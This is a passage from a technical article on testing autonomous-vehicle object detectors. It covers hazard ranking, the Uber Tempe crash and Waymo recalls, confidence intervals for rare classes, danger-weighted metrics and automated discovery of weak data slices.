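| School bus with stop arm out | 50 | 0.9 | 5 | 225 |
| Wheelchair user crossing | 20 | 0.2 | 50 | 200 |
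| Officer directing traffic | 10 | 0.8 | 10 | 80 |
| Plastic bag in the lane | 2,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 60 |
| Trash can at the kerb | 10,000 | 0.001 | 2 | 20 |
| Loose horse | 0.2 | 0.5 | 30 | 3 |

The car encounters 500 trash cans for every wheelchair user, but the wheelchair user has ten times the priority. The trash can's low priority applies only to classifying it as a trash can; the car still has to detect one that has rolled into the road.

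Estimates like these are often wrong by a factor of two or three, so the school bus and the wheelchair user are effectively tied. Sorting entries into a few broad bands makes more sense than relying on their exact order. Exposure is especially uncertain at the bottom of the table. If a team has recorded a million miles without seeing a loose horse, the true rate could still be as high as three per million miles at 95% confidence, and at that rate the horse would score 45 instead of 3. The score also leaves out how well the detector currently performs on each object. For rare objects, this is unknown until it is measured, and the ranking helps decide what to measure first.

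A total over all miles can also be unfair to small groups. Suppose that one pedestrian in 400 uses a wheelchair, and that a detector misses 20% of wheelchair users and 1% of everybody else. Among 40,000 pedestrians, it misses 20 wheelchair users and 399 others. Wheelchair users account for only about 5% of the misses, but each is 20 times as likely to be missed as another pedestrian. A team that finds this unacceptable needs another rule, such as a limit on how much worse the detector may perform for any identifiable group of people, whatever the group's score.

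### Exposure can change

A larger fleet will encounter a rare object more often, even if the rate per mile stays the same. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into a Waymo car that had driven past a stopped school bus, it noted that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had likely happened before. At that mileage, an event that occurs once in a million miles would happen about twice a week.

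Exposure also changes with the ODD. Lane closures with cones matter far more to a company that has just begun driving on freeways. Because a closure stays in one place, every car on that route meets it, and a single closure can produce half a dozen failures in one night. An average rate per mile does not capture this clustering.

Past frequency is no guide when someone places an object on purpose. A prankster who learns that a car will not move with a traffic cone in front of it can stop one car with each cone. Someone with worse intentions might look for an object that the car ignores, and others can copy any trick that works. For objects that are cheap and easy to place, ignoring *E* and ranking by *R* × *S* is safer. On the invented figures, the plastic bag then scores 0.03 and drops almost to the bottom, because even a wrong response to it does little harm. A shop mannequin left in the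 lane might score much higher if the car swerves into oncoming traffic to avoid it.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

The Tempe crash shows how much *R* depends on the software that receives the label. Uber's system used an object's label to assign it a goal. For instance, an object labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane had the goal of travelling along that lane. The software predicted the object's path from its goal and its tracking history (its earlier positions), but stopped using that history whenever the label changed. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from the car's data.

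| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
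| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but until the last second and a half the software never predicted that she would be in the car's way. Each time the software changed her label, it treated her as a new, motionless object. Even when a label lasted long enough for the software to use her past positions, it predicted that she would stay in the neighbouring lane, so a steady label of "vehicle" might not have saved her either.

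A steady label of "pedestrian" might have helped. The investigators' account is not entirely consistent on whether the system could have given her that label. They write that it never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk, but also that it gave pedestrians away from crosswalks no goal, though it could still predict their path from their observed speed if the label stayed the same. Apparently, then, the system could label someone at that spot a pedestrian, but it did not assume that a pedestrian there would cross.

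The software also limited the car's deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could build up to 5 m/s³. Under these limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so the software had to predict the collision a little more than two seconds before impact. It had detected the pedestrian more than three seconds before that point. At 1.2 seconds before impact, she was about 22 metres away. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the software was designed not to brake hard in that case. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown instead. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

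Perception, prediction, planning and human supervision all failed in this crash. The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the system misclassified her and kept changing the classification. The prediction software then discarded useful evidence, and the planner delayed braking. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk contributed to the crash. Uber had not adequately managed the risk from known limitations of its system, including how it handled people crossing between intersections.

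The ranking method would probably have caught this failure. People often cross away from crosswalks, the severity at 45 mph is close to the maximum, and rerunning recordings with altered labels would have revealed the lost tracking history. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. This reduces *R* for every object, including those nobody has thought to list.

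### Closed freeway lanes

Companies in the US file recalls for faulty driving software and usually fix it with an update. The filings are useful for testing a hazard list because the company has to describe the defect, although it is describing its own product. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes or construction zones on freeways at least 24 times between April and November 2026, and the company filed two recalls over these incidents.

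The earlier recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covered 3,871 vehicles and 13 of these events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, its clearest statement of a perceptual failure in the recalls discussed here. The company restricted freeway driving until it had measures for handling closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane.

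Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning fault, in which the software finds the closure but rates another hazard as worse, while in the second it does not find the closure at all. Waymo addressed both with an update that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Every driverless car had the update by June 29.

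It did not solve the problem. Eight more incidents followed between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo had sent out an update on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", three days before the last three cars drove into them, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

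The cause of the autumn incidents is less clear. Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, but credits it to California's Department of Motor Vehicles while linking to the federal filing, so it is hard to know whose diagnosis it is. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo mentioned only "unusual circumstances" in its public statement. Recognition may well have failed again, but the evidence does not establish it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It has no permanent fix yet, so it has shrunk the ODD by taking its cars off freeways, which reduces the exposure to zero for now.

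### Stopped school buses

A school bus with its stop arm out would be high on any reasonable list of objects the system must recognise. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, then set off again while its lights were still flashing. They had therefore recognised the bus, so the fault was not in the detector.

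The software had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no such trouble until a release on August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way and moved it on. The failure was in prediction and planning, so more pictures of school buses would not have helped. Waymo updated the affected cars between November 5 and November 17, 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles the following month. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The case is also a reason to retest the important entries after every software release, even one that leaves the detector unchanged.

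Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update, in at least one case because of a human error. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent in Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives no probable cause.

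Human assistance failed here. Perception may also have contributed, since the car would have been less likely to request help if it had classified the signals with high confidence, but the request could equally have been a routine check. Five other vehicles passed the bus during that stop, four of them before the car received a response.

It is unknown how many of the other incidents had a similar cause. Austin's school district counted 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that updates would fix the problem, according to The Robot Report. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall has worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the update was complete, and the query is partly meant to find out why. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (Wilson,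 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Citations are an incomplete measure because the police do not see every incident, but a long gap would still be encouraging.

Another Waymo recall, from May 2026, covered cars that on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they possibly could not cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On this description, detection worked and the fault was in planning, so adding images of floods to the detector's training data would have been the wrong remedy.

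### Intersections directed by hand

Waymo's other November 2026 recall concerns intersections where police officers or other emergency staff direct traffic. Claims Journal reported that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed the update for this recall on November 6, about two weeks before filing it.

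The car had evidently recognised both the officer and the signal. If the obstruction hid the officer from the sensors, a better detector would not have helped. In that case, the software probably failed to keep applying the last instruction until the officer came back into view. This would be a failure of tracking or planning, but the published account is not detailed enough to confirm it.

The hazard list's entry for "officer directing traffic" needs to include the case where the officer signals the car to wait and a truck then passes between them. Tests on single images can't show whether the car keeps waiting, because the officer is clearly visible before the truck arrives and hidden while it passes. The test has to be a recording or simulation long enough to include the signal, the obstruction and the car's response.

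## Measuring performance on a class with few examples

Once a team has listed the important objects, it needs to know how well the detector finds each one. There may be only a few dozen test examples of a rare object, and a single percentage then looks far more exact than it is.

### What forty strollers can prove

Suppose a test set contains 40 different strollers and the detector misses two. The measured miss rate is 5%, but with so few strollers, luck plays a large part in the result. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true miss rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the true rate were at the lower end of the interval, two or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, two or fewer would be equally rare. Here the interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%, or from about one stroller in 160 to one in six.

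Proving that a miss rate is low takes more objects than most people expect. If the true miss rate is *p*, a detector gets through *n* independent objects without a miss with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the test has to be long enough that a detector with a rate of exactly 1% would pass at most 5% of the time:

$$0.99^{n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

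The team therefore needs to test the detector on 299 independent strollers without a miss. To allow one miss, it needs 473 strollers, and to allow two, 628. It has to choose the number in advance, because adding strollers after each miss until the result is acceptable gives a poor detector several chances to pass. Even a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 strollers without a miss. Whether 1% is the right limit is a matter for the release decision.

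nuScenes is small by this standard. If its 1,072 stroller boxes come from only 27 strollers and a detector finds every one of them, we can conclude only that the detector's miss rate is probably below 10.5%.

### Frames and objects

The 299 strollers must all be different, because successive frames of one stroller look much alike and a detector that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the next. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that missed a car ahead in the same lane for 38 frames of nuScenes, or about 19 seconds. On Argoverse 2, which has ten frames a second, the same type of detector missed another car for about 16 seconds. Counting by frame gives 38 misses for the first failure and about 160 for the second, although the first lasted longer.

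A standard correction estimates how many independent observations the frames are worth. With *N* frames in total, *m* frames per object and a correlation *ρ* between the results on two frames of the same object, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For the 1,072 stroller boxes, with 40 frames per stroller and a correlation *ρ* of 0.5, this gives an effective sample size of about 52. If the detector finds each stroller either in every frame or in none, *ρ* is 1 and the effective sample size falls to 27.

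It is simpler to count each stroller once, using a rule the team sets beforehand. For example, the detector passes if, by the time the car would have to start braking, it has found the stroller and keeps finding it. Even then, ten strollers outside the same nursery on the same rainy morning are not quite independent. An engineer can allow for this by randomly resampling whole recordings with replacement many times and checking how much the result varies.

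The same caution applies to comparing two detectors. Suppose a new version finds five strollers that the old one missed, and misses none that the old one found. If the two versions were equally good, all five differences would still favor the same version about 6% of the time.

### Why average precision is unstable

AP is even less stable than recall on a small class, because it also depends on false alarms. In its simplest form, without the nuScenes refinements, an evaluator goes down the list of boxes from the highest confidence score, notes the precision at each correct box, adds these values and divides by the number of real objects. Take a test set with five strollers and a detector whose stroller boxes, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong and right:

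$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{2}+\frac{3}{4}\right) = 55\%$$

Now add one false alarm with a higher score than all the others:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{2}{3}+\frac{3}{5}\right) \approx 35\%$$

The detector finds the same three strollers in both cases, but a single mailbox with a high stroller score lowers its measured performance by 20 points. If there were 500 strollers and the other results stayed in the same proportions, one extra false alarm with the highest score would lower it by about one point.

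AP also changes with the mix of objects in the test set. Suppose a detector finds 70% of strollers and mistakes one adult in 1,000 for a stroller. In a test set with 10,000 adults and 100 strollers, it outputs 70 correct stroller boxes and 10 false ones, so its precision is 88%. With the same number of adults but only 10 strollers, it outputs 7 correct boxes and 10 false ones, and its precision falls to 41%. A low AP on a rare class can therefore mean that the detector misses most of the objects, that many of its detections are false, or both.

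### The 2022 study of rare classes

Peri and colleagues set out the problem of long-tailed 3D detection in 2022. They trained detectors on 18 nuScenes classes instead of the usual ten and grouped the classes by number of boxes into Many (more than 50,000), Medium (5,000 to 50,000) and Few (fewer than 5,000). The six Few classes are child, stroller, police officer, emergency vehicle, debris and personal mobility device. Newer detectors have outscored those in the 2022 paper, but its class grouping is still in use.

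Most of the experiments used CenterPoint, a lidar detector that looks for the centre of each object and then estimates its size. The table gives its AP, with each row adding one change to the row above. The group averages in the first row were calculated from the published scores for single classes.

| Version of CenterPoint | Many | Medium | Few | Child | Stroller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 67.0 | 31.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
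| One output head for all classes | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Broader labels in training | 77.1 | 45.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 8.7 |
| Camera filter | 77.1 | 49.0 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 31.6 |

The off-the-shelf version also learned all 18 classes, but it kept CenterPoint's original design, with a separate output branch for each group of similar classes. Extending this design put strollers, debris and emergency vehicles in the same branch, though they have little in common. Within a branch, the detector also deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box, even one of another class, and rare classes tend to have low scores. Peri and colleagues replaced the branches with a single head and deleted overlapping boxes only within the same class. This retrained version scored 76.4 on Many, 43.1 on Medium and 3.5 on Few.

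They gave each training object three labels, such as "child", "pedestrian" and "object", so that rare classes could share features with common ones. The camera filter then removed every lidar box that had no camera detection within a set distance. In a test without the filter, they stopped oversampling rare classes for the last quarter of training, which raised the Few score from 4.3 to 7.4 but lowered the Many score from 77.1 to 73.8.

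The filter can only delete boxes, so the rise in stroller AP from 8.7 to 31.6 must come from removing false alarms. The lidar detector must therefore have already found a good share of the strollers, which could not be inferred from its AP alone. Later work on combining cameras and lidar has raised scores on rare classes considerably further.

The group averages also hide differences between classes. The 3.5 on Few is the mean of six scores between 0.1 and 10.3, and emergency vehicles account for about half of their sum. Comparing groups across datasets is even riskier. The retrained CenterPoint scored 30.2 on the Few group of Argoverse 2, and Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because the dataset has more examples of its rare classes. More examples would help in training, but more examples in the test data would also raise AP even if the detector were no better.

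Peri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the effect on planning. A stroller usually has an adult pushing it, so detecting the adult might be enough, though they point out that a stroller can also be unattended.

### What the hierarchical metric counts

Peri and colleagues suspected that detectors often find rare objects but give them the wrong name, and they designed a hierarchical version of AP to check. It uses the tree of classes in nuScenes. Child, adult and stroller are all branches of "pedestrian", while "pedestrian", "vehicle" and "movable object" are branches of "object". Two classes with the same parent are at distance 1, and classes that meet only at "object" are at distance 2. To score the class "child", the evaluator takes all the boxes with the label "child" and calculates AP three times:

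1. At distance 0, a box on a child is correct and every other box is false. This is ordinary AP.
2. At distance 1, a box on a child is correct, but the evaluator ignores boxes on adults and other kinds of pedestrian. The rest are false.
3. At distance 2, the evaluator ignores boxes on any other labelled object, so only boxes that match no object at all are false.

Suppose a test set contains ten children. The detector labels 12 boxes "child": four on children, six on adults, one on a trash can and one on empty road. Of the other six children, five have boxes labeled "adult" and one has no box.

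| Distance | Correct | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 33% | 40% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 40% |

Precision more than doubles, but recall stays at 40% because the calculation leaves out boxes labelled "adult". The metric doesn't count a "child" box on an adult as a false positive, but it still counts a child as missed if the detector found the child and labelled it "adult".

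With the camera filter, CenterPoint's AP on children was 5.3 at distance 0, 15.2 at distance 1 and 16.9 at distance 2. Peri and colleagues took jumps like this as confirmation that detectors often find rare objects but confuse them with a related class. However, the jump only shows that many "child" boxes landed on other pedestrians. They argued for partial credit because calling a child an adult is better than missing the child, but the metric doesn't count that case. Before the filter, CenterPoint scored 0.1 on children at all three distances, which could mean either that it labelled every child as an adult or that it failed to detect any of them.

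They also published tables of which classes the detector confused, but these leave out objects without a matching box. The matching is also loose, because a box counts as a match if it is within 2 metres of an object's centre. A "stroller" box can therefore match the adult pushing the stroller.

### Recall under any label

A more direct check is to take the real children and ask how many have a box at all. For a class *c*, any-label recall is

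$$R_{\text{any}}(c) = \frac{\text{objects of class } c \text{ matched by a box of any class}}{\text{all objects of class } c}$$

Suppose a detector finds and correctly labels 40% of the children in a test set, finds another 50% but labels them wrongly, and misses the remaining 10%. Its ordinary recall is 40%, while its any-label recall, which counts every child found under any label, is 90%. A team should report the two separately, because wrong labels require better classification and missed children require better detection.

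Ma and colleagues report something close to this measure. CenterPoint finds 95.5% of pedestrians when any pedestrian label counts as correct, compared with 91.2% for CMT, a newer detector that uses both cameras and lidar. It is therefore plausible that many of the children, whose class had an AP of 0.1, did get a box. But the figure appears to pool all pedestrians, so it could hide a failure on children just as the benchmark's merged class does. The measure has to be calculated separately for each true class.

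Filling the scene with boxes inflates any-label recall, because there will then be a box near every child. Ma and colleagues attribute CMT's lower recall to its limit of 300 candidate objects per frame. An evaluator should therefore use the same confidence threshold as the car will and report the number of false boxes alongside recall. Each box should count for only one object, or the box on an adult will also count for the stroller in front of her.

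High any-label recall does not guarantee safe behaviour either. In Tempe, Uber's system tracked the pedestrian under one label or another for more than five seconds before the car hit her, so it would have scored almost perfectly on this measure.

### Weighting errors by danger

Ordinary recall gives the same weight to a stroller in the car's path and one on the far pavement. Several metrics instead give more weight to errors that could lead to a crash. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2020) describes an early example of a score that combines the chance of a collision with the harm it would do. The group applied it to a street scene after raising the speeds to create a collision course. The detector found five of nine objects without a false alarm, but one of the four it missed was a cyclist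 whom the car would probably have killed, so the safety score was zero.

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) rates each missed object by multiplying its criticality by its severity, both numbers between 0 and 1. Criticality depends largely on the time to collision, which is how long the car and the object would take to collide if both kept their course and speed. For a vehicle on a collision course, it is nearly 1 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and almost 0 at four seconds. Severity comes from statistical models of real injuries. The most serious miss in a frame then counts sixteen times and the next four times. In one simulated scene, the detector never reported a car approaching from the left. As the car came closer, the safety score for objects fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The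 scene shows how the safety score behaves, but it doesn't measure how often real detectors fail like this, because the missed detections were built into a simulated sensor.

Kaul and colleagues express the danger of an error as the braking it would require. If the car closes in on an object at speed Δ*v* from a distance *d*, and needs a time *t* to react, the deceleration it needs is

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(d - \Delta v\, t)}$$

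The score for a missed object is the highest deceleration the car would have needed to avoid it while the detector was missing it, assuming the object keeps its speed. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds needs to brake at 2.0 m/s², which is comfortable, if the detector first finds a stroller standing in its lane at 60 metres. At 30 metres the car needs 4.4 m/s², and at 20 metres it needs 7.3 m/s², which is an emergency stop. The score for a phantom, a box with no real object behind it, is the total speed the car would lose by braking for it.

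In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) evaluate where the detector places each box instead of weighting misses. A box that is too far away or too small on the side facing the car is worse than one that is slightly too close. Their combined score correlated at 0.925 with the collision rate in an earlier driving simulation, compared with 0.699 for mAP. But the new part of the score covers only objects that the detector found, so it does not reveal a missed stroller.

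These scores sometimes reverse the order of two systems:

| Systems compared | Ordinary measure | Danger-weighted measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, two older camera detectors (Volk and colleagues) | mAP: 0.64 and 0.51 | Safety score: 0.46 and 0.48 |
| AB3DMOT and CenterPoint, phantom cars in nuScenes (Kaul and colleagues) | Phantoms: 36,239 and 40,172 | Speed lost: 60,242 and 39,955 m/s |
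| Lidar on the car and at the roadside, and the car's own lidar and cameras (Liao and colleagues) | AP from the car's viewpoint: 67.5 and 61.9 | AP with more weight on the near side: 55.8 and 60.9 |

The reversal between Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 depends on a difference of 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. The result for phantoms is more convincing. AB3DMOT produced fewer of them, but they lasted longer, so a car would have braked more.

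Weighting by braking demand made less difference for missed objects. Kaul and colleagues compared three detectors on cars and trucks in two datasets, and in all four comparisons total braking demand ranked the detectors in the same order as a count of missed objects. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, had by far the fewest phantom cars in nuScenes, but it missed the most cars and had the highest braking total for them. Because all three detectors used the same confidence threshold, its ranking could change with a different one. The braking totals are also too high because the calculation does not account for lanes. About 90% of the missed cars in nuScenes that appeared to need hard braking were outside the path of the car carrying the sensors. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to pick out failures to examine, not to certify a system.

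The weights themselves can be wrong, most of all for pedestrians. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested several measures of criticality on simulated crash scenes. Time to collision identified only 3% of the critical pedestrians. Someone waiting at the kerb is not on a collision course until she steps out, so this measure does not count her as critical. A new measure, based on everywhere a pedestrian could walk in the next few seconds, identified 45%. The reference labels seem to come from a similar calculation, which probably favours the new measure, but it still missed more than half. A score that weights each miss by one of these measures would often give no penalty for missing a pedestrian about to cross.

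Severity models raise a different problem. At 50 km/h, the formulas in *EPSM* give a severity of 0.48 for hitting a five-year-old and 0.72 for hitting a 70-year-old, because older people are more easily injured. Failing to detect the child would then count as the smaller error, which few developers would accept as a policy.

Weighting by danger also makes an average over a small sample more uncertain. If one of 40 strollers counts sixteen times as much as most of the others and another counts four times as much, the weighted average is about as uncertain as a plain average over 11 strollers. None of these studies gives a separate score for strollers or wheelchair users. For a rare class, danger weights are most useful for deciding which misses to look at first, and the report should still include the unweighted counts.

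### A reporting template

A useful report on a rare class fits in a small table. The invented figures here describe a test on 40 different strollers at the confidence threshold the car will use. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Strollers | Up to 30 m | 30 to 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Different strollers tested | 40 | 40 |
| Found under any label | 38, or 95% (83–99%) | 20, or 50% (34–66%) |
| Found as "stroller" | 26, or 65% (48–79%) | 6, or 15% (6–30%) |
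| Found as "adult" | 9 | 12 |
| Found under another label | 3 | 2 |
| Not found | 2 | 20 |
| False "stroller" boxes per hour | 3 | 11 |

The count comes first because it limits what we can conclude from the other figures. The rows for wrong labels show how real strollers were mislabelled, which is the direction of confusion that matters. Mislabelling the nine strollers within 30 metres as "adult" may be harmless if the car would respond to an adult in the same way. Rerunning the planner with the changed label can test this.

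The distance bands are necessary because performance can fall sharply with distance. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the best detector had an AP of 37.0 on children within 30 metres and 1.5 on those farther away. Its AP on strollers fell only from 42.0 to 40.5, which would be remarkable if it held up, but we can't judge how reliable the second figure is without knowing how many distant strollers were in the test.

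The distance bands should be based on the car's stopping distance. For a car that needs about 42 metres to stop, like Uber's at 45 mph, the 30–50 metre column matters most, and in that range the invented detector misses half the strollers.

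## Finding weak subgroups in labelled data

A team has separate results for strollers only if somebody thought to count strollers separately. The team may have overlooked other groups, such as people pushing bicycles, or children within a class that covers all pedestrians. Slice discovery automatically searches labelled data for weak subgroups that nobody thought to count. Its results are useful leads, but many turn out to be wrong, so a team has to check each one on new data.

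### What counts as a weak slice

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a describable property, such as stop signs in snow. Let *e*(*S*) be the error rate on slice *S* and *e*(*D*) the error rate on the whole test set *D*. The slice is weak if

$$e(S) - e(D) > \tau$$

and a person can say what its members have in common. The margin *τ* is a choice, often 10 or 20 percentage points. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, compare the slice with everything outside it instead of with the whole set, which makes almost no difference when the slice is rare.

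Without the second condition, the problem would be trivial. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* that the set of all misclassified examples passes the numerical test, but an engineer learns nothing new from it. A subgroup such as "stop signs in snow" is useful because an engineer can record more examples of it, or keep the car out of snowy regions for now.

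### Searching recorded attributes

If every object in the test set comes with recorded attributes, such as weather, time of day and distance, a program can check the model's performance on each combination of them. Twenty attributes with four values each give 80 slices defined by one attribute, 3,040 defined by two and 72,960 defined by three.

Most programs shorten the search by skipping combinations of conditions that would leave too few examples. Adding a condition can never make a slice larger, so if only eight pedestrians appear in fog, at most eight appear in fog at night. If eight is too few, the program can skip every combination that includes fog. *AutoSlicer* (2022) notes that algorithms for finding frequent combinations of items typically rely on this rule. Programs can't use error rates to skip combinations in the same way, because a subgroup can have a higher or lower error rate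 than the group it belongs to.

SliceLine, a widely used program of this kind, searches with matrix operations and ranks slices by a score that combines error and size. DivExplorer ranks them by divergence, the difference between a statistic on the slice and the same statistic on the whole dataset. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) defines the statistic so that it can exclude some items, so a team can search for high miss rates among real objects and, separately, for false alarms.

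The minimum subgroup size is a problem for rare objects. If the minimum is ten, the search won't report a subgroup of eight wheelchair users in fog, even if the detector misses all of them.

Driving images seldom come with detailed attributes, so Gannamaneni and colleagues had CLIP, a vision-language model, assign them. An expert takes a list of attributes from the ODD, such as a pedestrian's age, clothing colour and how much of the body is hidden. CLIP picks a value for each pedestrian, and SliceLine searches the result. CLIP makes mistakes, especially with distant or partly hidden people, and the mistakes dilute a weak slice. Suppose that a share *a* of the pedestrians labelled "child" really are children, that a share *b* of those labelled "not a child" really are not, and that the detector's miss rates in these two groups are *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>0</sub>. The corrected miss rate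 for children is

$$e(\text{child}) = \frac{b\,e_1 - (1-a)\,e_0}{a+b-1}$$

With *a* = 60%, *b* = 98%, *e*<sub>1</sub> = 20% and *e*<sub>0</sub> = 5.5%, the true miss rate is 30%, 1.5 times the observed rate. The formula assumes that the detector is no more likely to miss a child whom CLIP has mislabelled than one it has labelled correctly. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this does not always hold, since a child in deep shadow is difficult for both models. They derive extra terms for this case, but estimating them takes a lot of hand labelling.

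### Clustering the errors

Other methods do without attributes. They start from embeddings, in which similar images lie close together, and look for regions with many errors. Domino works in three steps:

1. CLIP turns each image into an embedding.
2. A mixture model sorts the images into slices. It treats each slice as a cloud of points with its own centre and spread, its own mix of true classes and its own mix of predicted classes.
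3. The program averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. From a list of thousands of phrases, it then picks the one whose embedding best matches what is left. For misread stop signs, this would ideally be "snow".

In the second step, the program looks for the clouds that make the data most probable, by maximising

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i \mid j)\,P(y_i \mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid j)^{\gamma}$$

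where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of image *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* its true class, *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* the predicted class and *j* runs over the slices. A high *γ* favours slices whose images share the same kind of error, and a low *γ* favours slices whose images look alike.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces a simpler method, PlaneSpot. It compresses the tested model's embedding, taken just before the last layer, to two dimensions and adds the model's confidence as a third. It then groups the points with a mixture model and ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors. A small group therefore ranks below a large one with the same error rate.

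Mixture models seem a reasonable choice for the grouping. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compared one with a simpler linear layer on a task made from handwritten digits. The mixture model's slices carried more information about the concepts in the images, by up to about 10 points of accuracy.

### How many planted slices the methods recover

To measure how well slice discovery works, researchers need models whose weak slices they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases, they made a subclass rare, at 1% to 10% of its class. In others, they linked a class to a second feature, as chest drains are linked to pneumothorax, or mislabelled some examples of one subclass. Earlier methods recovered at most 23% of the planted slices, and Domino recovered 36%.

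Even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the planted slices. These slices were also not especially rare by the standards of driving data, since children make up less than 1% of the pedestrians in nuScenes.

The source of the embedding made a large difference. On photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues counted how many of the ten images that best fitted each discovered slice belonged to the planted one. With trained models, CLIP's embeddings scored nearly 15 points higher on this measure than the tested model's own. The gap was much smaller when the model had learned a shortcut, probably because its embedding must then represent the shortcut. If a model never learned to distinguish a rare group, its embedding may scatter the group's members among other images, where no clustering method can find them.

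Plumb and colleagues planted blind spots by giving certain kinds of training images the wrong label. They counted how many each method found, first with simple synthetic shapes and then with COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Spotlight and Barlow are two earlier methods.

| Method | Found, synthetic shapes | Found, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
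| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

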